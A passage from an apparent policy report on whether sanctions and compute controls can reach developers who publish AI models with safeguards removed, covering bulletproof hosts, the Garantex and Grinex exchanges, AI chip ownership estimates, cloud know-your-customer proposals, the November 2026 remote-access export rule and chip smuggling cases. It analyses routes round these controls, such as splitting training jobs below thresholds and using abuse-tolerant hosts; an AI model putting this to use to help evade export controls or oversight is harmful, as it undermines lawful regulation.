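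The November action also covered Media Land, another St Petersburg host, and its director, Aleksandr Volosovik. He had been in the business for at least a decade when Krebs on Security's *Meet the World's Biggest 'Bulletproof' Hoster* (2019) publicly traced his likely identity. His service eventually failed. In April 2026 a customer complained on a crime forum that it had been down for days, and regular customers began to leave, according to Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026). A Moscow court had put Volosovik under house arrest in a payment fraud case, which may have had nothing to do with the sanctions.

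### Garantex and Grinex

Crypto exchanges let customers swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. The US Treasury sanctioned Garantex, an exchange operating mainly from Moscow, in April 2022, and linked more than $100 million of its transactions to criminals and illegal markets. Garantex kept operating for almost three years. It changed the addresses of its crypto wallets daily so that American exchanges could not easily recognise and block its payments. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that American and British officials were examining more than $20 billion in transfers through Garantex. The US Justice Department later said the exchange had handled at least $96 billion in transactions since April 2019, three years before the sanctions.

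Garantex operated through three years of sanctions, then suspended its services within days of losing its web infrastructure and access to some of its funds. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its web domains and servers. At about the same time Tether froze roughly $28 million in Garantex's wallets. Tether issues the largest stablecoin, a cryptocurrency pegged to an ordinary currency, and can block any wallet that holds its coins. The seizure and the freeze came so close together that it is hard to say which mattered more.

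Garantex's successor, Grinex, opened within weeks. Garantex's staff moved customers' balances there, partly through A7A5, a new stablecoin pegged to the rouble, whose issuer had no reason to cooperate with the US government. When the Treasury sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, it said the exchange had already handled billions of dollars in transactions. Much of Garantex's business therefore seems to have survived, though the published totals do not show what share of its customers moved to Grinex.

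Market-wide figures are not enough to judge how well sanctions on exchanges work. Chainalysis' *Crypto Sanctions* (2026) reported that the volume of sanctions evasion driven by states such as Russia and Iran rose 694% in 2025. Much of that increase reflects how badly those governments needed a way around the banks, and the volume might have been higher without the sanctions on exchanges.

American prosecutors have also targeted the computing that such businesses rent. In June 2026 they seized a cloud account that held the internal systems of several subsidiaries of Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Seizes Backend Infrastructure Used by the Huione Group*. Prosecutors allege that the subsidiaries helped fraudsters move stolen cryptocurrency into banks.

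### Cost, lost service and deterrence

Sanctions on a supplier could harm the firm itself, take a service away from its customers, or scare other suppliers out of the business. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

There is good evidence that sanctions impose some costs on the firms they target. Aeza needed a new director and new front companies, and one of the men sanctioned in November had allegedly set up new companies and payment methods for it, according to Willkie's *United States joins Australia and the United Kingdom to sanction Media Land* (2025). The amount is unknown because nobody has published Aeza's accounts.

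MaxiDed's records give a rough idea of how large a loss a hosting company could recover by raising prices. If sanctions had cost it a hypothetical $200,000, it would have lost about five years of its average profit. With the 1,620 active servers it had at its peak, it could have recovered the money in a year by charging about $10 more per server each month, a 7% rise on a $146 server. Customers with the riskiest activities were already paying far more than the ordinary price, so many of them would probably have paid the increase, though customers with safer alternatives might have left.

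Loss of service is easier to observe, and it has mostly followed disconnections, seizures and arrests. McColo's customers lost their control servers, and Volosovik's customers lost their hosting for days. But Aeza customers whose address blocks moved to Hypercore may have noticed little.

Seizing a hosting company's domain can leave its service running. In October 2026 the FBI seized Virtualine's main web domain. Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the criminal money that the analysis firm TRM Labs traced to bulletproof hosts that year, according to Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*. TRM cautioned that losing a domain makes a service harder to find but does not prove that its operators have stopped or that customers have lost their servers.

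Some governments now combine takedowns with sanctions. In May 2026, European police took down the infrastructure of First VPN Service, which helped ransomware gangs hide their location. The US Treasury sanctioned the service in July, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026). Sanctions that follow a takedown may make rebuilding harder, because the operators need new suppliers just when those suppliers become afraid to deal with them.

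The evidence that sanctions deter other criminal hosts is weak. When Britain sanctioned Media Land, the National Crime Agency (2025) predicted that the measure would make it harder for criminals to plan, launch and profit from their schemes. Nine months later, Intel 471 found that new hosts had entered the market as established ones failed, leaving it more fragmented. One established operator, ccweb, stopped selling openly around the time of the Aeza sanctions, and Intel 471 considers a connection possible but unconfirmed. Sanctions may also have deterred some people from starting a bulletproof host, which a market survey would not detect. Still, criminals could keep renting servers because enough newcomers were willing to take the risk.

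### How quickly ordinary suppliers leave

Sanctions had a much faster effect on companies that had never intended to break the law. Autistici/Inventati, a volunteer-run Italian collective, had provided activists with free email, websites and other services since 2001. On 26 August 2026 the United States sanctioned it under an executive order also used against al Qaeda's financiers. The State Department accused it of providing services to violent left-wing extremists, though not of organising attacks. The collective rejected the accusation and said it offered tools for "digital self-defense".

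Two days later, the American non-profit that runs the .org registry suspended the collective's domain, and its Italian bank, Banca Etica, suspended its account, according to Reddick (2026), in *Italian tech collective Autistici/Inventati shuts down after US terrorist designation*. The bank condemned the political use of sanctions but complied. It said refusing would have put its survival at risk, according to Whittaker (2026), in *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions*. The collective also lost its payment processor within a week.

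These suppliers withdrew well before they had to. The designation did not ban the collective in Italy, and a Treasury licence gave companies until 25 September to wind down their dealings (Autistici/Inventati, *Press Release*, 2026). The bank acted four weeks before that deadline. The registry has not publicly said that it acted because of the sanctions, but the timing makes this likely.

On 6 September, eleven days after the designation, the collective announced that it would shut down. About 16,000 mailboxes and 10,000 blogs would shut down with it. The volunteers said they could not expose people close to them to legal and financial consequences.

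Aeza faced far more serious accusations and survived, partly because it was willing to hide. Its staff used front companies and new payment methods, and its remaining suppliers either did not know who they were dealing with or did not mind. Autistici/Inventati was a legally registered association with a well-known name, an ordinary bank account and volunteers who lived within reach of the law. It might have lasted longer if its volunteers had been willing to act like a criminal host.

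In the supplier's model, Banca Etica had much to lose and little to earn from one non-profit's account. A bulletproof host, by contrast, makes its money from customers that others refuse. It expects some of its servers, domains and companies to be shut down, includes the cost in its prices, and may gain customers when a more cautious competitor leaves.

### A host for AI developers

A mainstream host or model hub would probably respond to a threat of sanctions much as Banca Etica did. A volunteer-run site for AI models would also be vulnerable through its domain, bank and donations, even if most of its users had done nothing wrong.

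Developers who lost their host could find a new one more easily than a ransomware gang can. Their models are generally legal, so they could first try any ordinary company that no government had threatened. MaxiDed had 394 suppliers, which suggests there are many such companies. Developers would have to turn to criminal hosts only if governments pressured most of those companies or made hosting such models a crime. They might still be able to afford it, since MaxiDed's typical abuse-tolerant virtual server cost $35 a month, although heavy download traffic would add to the bill.

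Developers who moved their models from a hub to an obscure server would lose the hub's audience. A botnet's operator needs a server that infected computers can find, but a hobbyist wants strangers to discover and try a model. Many of the people who published one model on a free account would probably not pay for such a server. The owners of the few persistent accounts that supply most of the copies might well pay.

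Such a move would also make the developers harder to watch. The advice on bulletproof hosting that American agencies published in November 2025 aimed to force criminals back to legitimate companies that answer complaints and legal requests. Threatening a mainstream hub until it expels AI developers does the opposite, because it pushes them towards hosts that ignore both. If a government instead asked the hub to remove particular models without closing the developers' accounts, it could still send the hub further requests about them.

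## How much AI computing power a few companies own

AI computing power has far fewer owners than ordinary web hosting does. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch left out the first quarter of 2026 because that quarter's figures were not yet final.

All five companies, known as hyperscalers, are headquartered in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone holds the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world total. Meta has about 2.3 million, and the other three have about 7 million combined. In principle, this gives the US government a strong chokepoint, since it could reach most of the world's AI chips through five companies. The chokepoint is less useful against small developers,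 who need very little capacity and can rent it from many other firms.

### How Epoch AI makes the estimate

The unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is approximate because chips also differ in memory and software.

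Epoch first uses mostly company revenue and average prices to estimate how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or deployed. It then assigns those chips to owners. The chips that Google and Amazon designed are simple to assign because the two companies kept nearly all of them through 2025.

Nvidia's chips are harder to assign to owners because Nvidia does not publish what each customer buys. It has said that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital budget during an AI spending boom, so Epoch raised its 2025 estimate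 to about 13%.

Large buyers also get discounts of perhaps 5–10%, so their money buys more chips than the average price implies. If they make up half of the market and pay 10% less than everyone else, the correction is:

(1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.06

Epoch would then add about 6% to their chip count.

Most of the analysts' estimates date from 2024 or early 2025, and there is little evidence about Oracle. Epoch is least confident about the number of Amazon's Trainium chips. The count also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, as well as gaming cards in people's homes. Still, the five companies' share would fall to half only if they owned about 4 million fewer H100-equivalents than Epoch estimates.

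A bigger problem with these figures is that chips can be installed months after they are sold. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only 12 to 16 million were probably running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The totals also go out of date quickly. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives Epoch's figures for more than 60 very large data centres in July 2026. Together, these centres came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed capacity, which implies a world total of about 44 million. That total is rough because some of the data centres were still under construction.

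The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled during 2025, from about 7 million to 20 million. The five companies' share grew, but the amount owned by everyone else still more than doubled, so small developers had more places to rent from.

### Owning, renting out and using

The company that owns a chip often isn't the one using it. Hyperscalers rent some of their chips to cloud customers, give some to their own AI laboratories, and use others for products such as search and advertising. Epoch does not know which of these uses is the largest. Meta has no cloud business, and it uses much of its capacity to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram and Facebook.

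OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much computing capacity five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
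| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, plus some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centres |

The OpenAI figure is fairly reliable. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power capacity that OpenAI disclosed, and a separate calculation from the company's reported cloud spending gave nearly the same answer. The Anthropic figure rests largely on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors, according to Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). For Google and Meta, Epoch had to guess how each company divides its chips between its AI laboratory and everything else.

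Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the world's running capacity if the total was 16 million, and 51% if it was 12 million.

Nobody publishes how much of the hyperscalers' capacity is open to other customers, but these figures allow a rough ceiling. The hyperscalers own about 14.2 million H100-equivalents. Meta's 2.3 million are not for rent. Google uses about half of its 5 million outside its cloud business, which removes another 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic use about 2.9 million, most of it rented from these companies:

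14.2 − 2.3 − 2.5 − 2.9 = 6.5 million

The ceiling could be nearly a million higher, because some of OpenAI's capacity comes from CoreWeave, a separate company. But Microsoft and Amazon also need chips for their own products, Google's cloud business uses some to run Google's own models for corporate customers, and some chips were not yet installed. So at most about half of what the five companies own is available to everyone else, and the real share is probably much lower.

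Pressure on a hyperscaler would therefore mainly affect its own divisions and a few very large customers, which a government could just as well pressure directly.

Rental arrangements also change faster than ownership. In 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to rent an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The deal also covers part of a second site and is worth up to $15 billion a year. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers, so two companies can supply the computing power for a single job.

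### The other 29%

If the world total is 20 million H100-equivalents, the amount outside the five hyperscalers is:

0.29 × 20 million = 5.8 million

CoreWeave, the largest of the specialist AI clouds known as neoclouds, owned about 850,000 of these. It has cited an outside estimate that it was bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. xAI had about 550,000, and the carmaker Tesla reported 120,000 for its own use.

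Chinese companies officially owned a little over 5% of the world's AI computing power, or just over 1 million H100-equivalents. Smugglers had brought in perhaps another 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Chinese sites are still small by American standards. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's largest, which is the largest AI data centre in the world, though that is still far more than a hobbyist needs.

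The remaining owners hold about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch does not fully break down. Dozens of smaller neoclouds probably own most of these. Many of those neoclouds overlap with what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States promote and companies usually own. These projects brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Universities and public laboratories hold some of the rest, but Epoch does not give a separate figure for them. One AMD chip, the MI300A, goes mainly to scientific machines such as those at American national laboratories.

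Location matters as well as ownership, because a court can more easily order a company to switch off machines in the court's own country. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and about 18% in other countries. Any American campaign against small developers would need the cooperation of those other countries' governments.

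### Small jobs and large ones

The 5.8 million H100-equivalents outside the hyperscalers could support a very large number of jobs if developers used them only for fine-tuning, but far fewer if they used them to train the largest models. The table shows how many jobs of each size the chips could run at once. The chip numbers are round figures, except the 5,000 for Kimi K2.5, which assumes a five-week run.

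| Job | H100s needed at once | Jobs that would fit in 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | 8 | 725,000 |
| Mid-sized training run | 500 | 11,600 |
| Training Kimi K2.5 | 5,000 | 1,160 |
| Frontier training run | 100,000 | 58 |

The estimate of 58 frontier runs is too high. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, so they are normally in one data centre or in a few with very fast connections. Most of the 5.8 million H100-equivalents are spread across many owners and already have users. Outside the five hyperscalers, probably only CoreWeave, SpaceX and perhaps a few others could offer one customer 100,000 H100-equivalents.

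Such a customer would also be easy to notice. Based on Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4, training a model of that size would take 100,000 H100s nearly five months and cost about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the compute seller cancelled the contract halfway through, the developer would have few other suppliers to turn to.

If each of the 1,055 accounts that 10a Labs found publishing models with their safeguards removed rented eight H100s around the clock, they would need 8,440 chips in total, or about 0.15% of the capacity outside the hyperscalers. If governments persuaded all five hyperscalers and the owners of 99% of the remaining capacity to refuse these developers, the last 1% would still be 58,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 7,250 eight-chip jobs at once. A small fine-tuning job takes only hours, so the same eight chips could serve several developers in a day.

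Price would not stop them either. At $2 per chip-hour, eight H100s cost about $380 a day. Rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, which raises that to about $500 a day. If a cloud provider that didn't vet its customers charged the same premium as MaxiDed, the criminal hosting marketplace, the price would be roughly $770 a day. That might deter a student, but not a business or a determined group.

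Concentrated ownership therefore gives strong leverage over anyone who wants to train a frontier model, but very little over someone who fine-tunes a small one. The 5,000-chip run falls in between. A collective attempting a run of that size could choose among more suppliers than a frontier laboratory could, but it would be a major customer for most small cloud providers, and a cautious provider might well ask what the collective was doing.

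Large AI companies may shrink the rental market even without government pressure. In a simple illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and their share grows by a third each year. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The remaining 20% of a much larger total could still run an enormous number of eight-chip jobs, but renters would have to compete for it.

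### Dependence on Nvidia and lenders

Small clouds may be less independent than their number suggests, because most buy from the same supplier. Nvidia designed the chips that provide more than 66% of the world's AI computing capacity, and its share among neoclouds is probably higher, since Google and Amazon mostly keep the chips they design. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designed them.

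Neoclouds also need a lot of outside money. CoreWeave earned $5.1 billion in revenue in 2025 but planned to spend $30–35 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. AI companies can use their chips as security for loans. A lender or chip maker could therefore make customer checks a condition of the next loan or delivery, and a cloud that depended on both would find it hard to refuse.

This objection is serious for large training runs. A cloud company that wants to host them must keep buying new chips, because the newest ones do the same work more cheaply. Epoch estimates that the last frontier model to use a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release. Losing access to new chips would gradually force the company out of that business.

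Concentrated ownership of AI computing power matters much less to a hobbyist, who can fine-tune a small model on old chips. If a chip maker stops selling to a cloud company, the company can still rent out its existing machines for years to customers with modest needs.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to protect small clouds. It invests in neoclouds partly to prevent a few hyperscalers from dominating the market for its chips, and cutting off the neoclouds would leave it more dependent on those large buyers. To make Nvidia cut them off, a government would have to threaten it with a bigger loss than that dependence would cause.

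Nvidia would struggle to enforce such conditions even if it wanted to, because many of its chips pass through server manufacturers and distributors before they reach a data centre. Smugglers took an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world total, into China despite American export controls. A chip maker that can lose track of whole shipments has little chance of knowing who rented eight chips for an afternoon.

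Lenders are in no better position, because they can see a cloud's accounts and the value of its chips but not what each customer runs. They could require the cloud to investigate anyone who rents thousands of chips, and the cloud could afford to, because each of these customers brings in so much money. Investigating every customer who rents eight chips would cost far more relative to the revenue, so a small cloud with little else to sell would be tempted to do only superficial checks.

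## Customer checks and licences for cloud providers and chip resellers

A cloud provider knows far more about a customer who rents eight chips than the provider's lenders or chip supplier do. It has the customer's account name, email address, payment method and the IP addresses they log in from. Because it bills by the hour, it also records which chips the customer used, how many and for how long.

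The provider can also infer what kind of work a customer is running. Training keeps many chips busy for weeks and makes them exchange data constantly, while the load on chips that answer users' questions rises and falls with the time of day. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that providers could use such signals to recognise large training runs without reading a customer's data.

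A provider can learn very little about a job's purpose from the signals. Teaching a model Māori and teaching it to stop refusing dangerous requests can each take three hours on the same chips. To tell the two jobs apart, the provider would have to inspect the training text or the finished model, and business customers generally expect it not to look at either.

A suspicious provider can ask for documents, limit the number of chips an account may rent, report the customer to the authorities or close the account. Closing an account works immediately, whereas a chip seller has little control over a chip once it has shipped. But closure only stops work that is still running, and a customer who has finished a small fine-tuning job has probably already downloaded the result.

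### Proposals for know-your-customer rules

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim set out a detailed scheme, based on banking rules, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The government would set a threshold of computing power, high enough to exempt ordinary developers, and adjust it as the technology changed. Above the threshold, providers would verify their customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim considered this more precise than a ban on chip exports, because a government could let a foreign company rent a little computing power but not a lot. They also wanted other countries to adopt similar rules, since customers could otherwise go abroad.

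*Governing Through the Cloud* gave providers four jobs: protecting AI models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers say about their work, and enforcing the law by refusing service. Both papers focused on the most advanced models. At the time, the US government required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Training Kimi K2.5 took about one-seventeenth of that number, and the fine-tuning job in the earlier example would take about one twenty-millionth.

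The US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule in January 2024. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to collect every foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and verify their identity. This check had no minimum size. American customers would only have had to show that they were American. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and Commerce could have ordered them to restrict particular customers or whole countries.

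The Biden administration did not finalize the rule before leaving office. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the AI reports. The identity checks were based on an older order, which Trump signed at the end of his first term, but Commerce still does not appear to have completed the rule.

Customer checks have instead entered American law through export controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs those controls, agreed to consider licences for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. One condition was that buyers check who uses the chips remotely. The same month, Congress was moving towards tighter limits on cloud access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) said the two developments together sent mixed signals about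 American goals.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore lawfully rent one in another country. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. He adds that the US government had largely chosen this system.

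The US government first restricted chips for Chinese companies' own data centres abroad. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it would require licences for advanced chips going to firms headquartered in China, even when their data centres were elsewhere, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, and it did not restrict rentals from other companies.

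The rental rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Commerce issued it as an "interim final rule", which let the department skip the usual consultation beforehand, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The 2024 proposal had gone through that consultation and stalled.

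Under the new rule, anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere outside the United States will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

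"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second at its peak:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or roughly 220 of the newer B300s, which have a TPP of around 54,000 each. Running non-stop, 760 H100s would take just over seven months to train Kimi K2.5. At the 2026 price of about $2.60 per chip-hour, they would cost about $47,000 a day.

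Operators cannot avoid the threshold simply by spreading a customer across several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources and balance work as a single unit. The rule also covers later changes of use. An operator that buys chips to serve a Brazilian bank and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold would need a licence at that point.

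It is less clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. Morrison Foerster describes computing power supplied to "companies", while Wiley describes power supplied to a single entity. If all the customers count together, 96 small Chinese firms renting eight H100s each would push a data centre over the limit.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or they may "face future export restrictions". Commerce is relying on the operators' need for more chips, so companies that expect to replace their machines every few years have a stronger reason to comply than those that plan to run their existing chips until they wear out. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments open to challenge.

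A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these as countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. The Commerce Department also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. This resembles secondary sanctions, but it threatens the governments of the countries where suppliers operate as well as the suppliers.

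### How chip sellers and lenders reacted

The rule lets a data centre rent up to about 760 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. Within a week, companies that sell Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese renters. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, attributes this to a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. Nvidia's own limit had been much looser. In early November it was asking cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

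Nvidia also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

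This is over-compliance like the banks', and it happened quickly. A seller has little to gain from one neocloud's Chinese customers and much to lose if Commerce blocks its exports. Refusing them all is also easier than working out whether a neocloud's customers add up to more than 12,000,000 TPP.

A rule that makes computing power scarcer for large Chinese companies may make it slightly cheaper for other renters, including hobbyists in other countries. Thousands of B300 chips that were mostly meant for data centres with Chinese customers have come up for sale, and B300 rental prices have fallen by about 7% in a month.

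### Developers outside the rule

The rule hardly affects diffuse developers, because it depends on where a company has its headquarters and on how much computing power the data centre supplies. A pseudonymous team has no headquarters to look up. A small firm that removes safeguards from models could rent 10,000 chips without triggering the rule, because its headquarters are in the United States. The student in Cyprus uses far too little computing power to trigger it by himself.

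Checks on other customers could still catch some of these developers. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership, but an operator can probably avoid most of that work. Suppose it has 10,000 H100s and has confirmed that the customers renting 9,300 of them have no Chinese parent. The other 700 chips are below the threshold whoever rents them, so the operator could leave its smallest customers anonymous. It would need to check them only if its chip supplier insisted on no Chinese customers at all, as some suppliers now reportedly do.

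The rule could have a larger effect indirectly, because many safeguard-stripped models are built on Chinese base models. If Chinese companies have less computing power for training, their next open-weight models may arrive later or be less capable, leaving the hobbyists who alter them with older or weaker models. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more at home and use foreign data centres to run finished models. But Western companies also publish open-weight models, and the existing Chinese ones will remain available, so any effect would be gradual.

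### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule regulates remote access through the chips that make it possible, because BIS has traditionally controlled the movement of goods and remote access doesn't involve moving any. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote access itself. According to Gear Live, a technology news site, the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 13 January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on its version by the summer. In early December, Nanos and colleagues listed the bill among the legislation still to come.

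The Act would matter most for data centres inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. The November rule covers exports and transfers in other countries, so it does not prevent this. The Act would also give BIS a firmer legal basis if a cloud company challenged the rule in court.

The Act would do little about American hobbyists, since it concerns foreign users of controlled technology. BIS could write rules under it for small foreign customers, but would first need a reason to treat a few hours' use of eight chips as a national security threat.

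### Chip resellers and smuggling cases

Nvidia sells many of its chips to server manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro, which typically build them into eight-chip machines. A manufacturer may sell these directly to a cloud company, or to a distributor that may sell them to a smaller reseller. Each company knows its own buyer but often knows only what that buyer says about where the machines will go next.

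Most of the main criminal cases of 2025 and 2026 involved small companies in the middle of this chain.

| Case | Alleged scale | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million | Three men, on fraud charges |
| California, August 2025 | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Two people linked to a small trading company |
| Florida, November 2025 | About 400 older A100 chips, plus attempted shipments of newer ones | Four people, some of whom used a company registered as an estate agent |
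| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | A small company and its owner, who pleaded guilty, and two other men |
| New York, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a Southeast Asian company, with at least $510 million worth allegedly reaching China | A co-founder of Super Micro and two others |

In the Texas case, the authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Prosecutors did not charge Nvidia or a server manufacturer as a company in any of the American cases. In the banking cases, by contrast, HSBC and BNP Paribas themselves paid billions, and other banks took notice.

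The prosecutions probably cover a small share of the smuggled chips. Even if every server in the New York case had reached China, the American cases would total about $2.7 billion. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would buy 67,500 chips, about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. A much larger case may follow, as US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed had made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia.

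Other estimates vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a best guess of 140,000. Nanos and colleagues say that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts correspond to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, so at the same ratio:

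1.5 × (1.74 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 1.4 million H100-equivalents

That is more than twice Epoch's central estimate but within its range, and the SemiAnalysis figure is nearly a year more recent.

SemiAnalysis's public evidence comes from trade statistics, which are weaker evidence than the firm claims when it calls them "infallible". China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Some gap would exist even without smuggling, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. The same customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. The average price is better evidence, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost about $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for an ordinary server. But some of them might have been H200 machines covered by the new licences. The firm's estimate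 also relies on private sources that outsiders cannot check.

The supplier's model helps to explain why resellers take the risk. The largest civil fine for an export violation is usually twice the value of the transaction. For a reseller who makes a 40% profit on a shipment, the fine alone outweighs the profit only if:

chance of detection × 2 > 0.4

The fine would deter resellers only if the chance of detection were above 20%, so it is too small if the authorities find only about one shipment in ten. Prison is a stronger deterrent, because the law allows up to 20 years for a deliberate violation, but only for resellers whom American prosecutors can reach.

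Demand also keeps smuggling profitable. Downing reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s in early November, before the rental rule came out. If Chinese companies can no longer rent as much abroad, some will presumably offer smugglers even more.

Smuggling networks matter to governments that want to limit China's computing power, but most diffuse developers do not need them. Outside the embargoed countries, developers can legally rent the same chips by the hour.

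### Splitting jobs and moving abroad

A government would have to lower the threshold drastically for cloud checks to catch diffuse developers. A developer who needs 5,000 H100s could in theory stay below a limit of 760 by splitting the work among seven unconnected providers. This would be awkward, because the sites would need fast connections to one another and might then count as linked. A fine-tuning job on one eight-chip server would not need splitting, because it would fall below any threshold that exempted ordinary customers.

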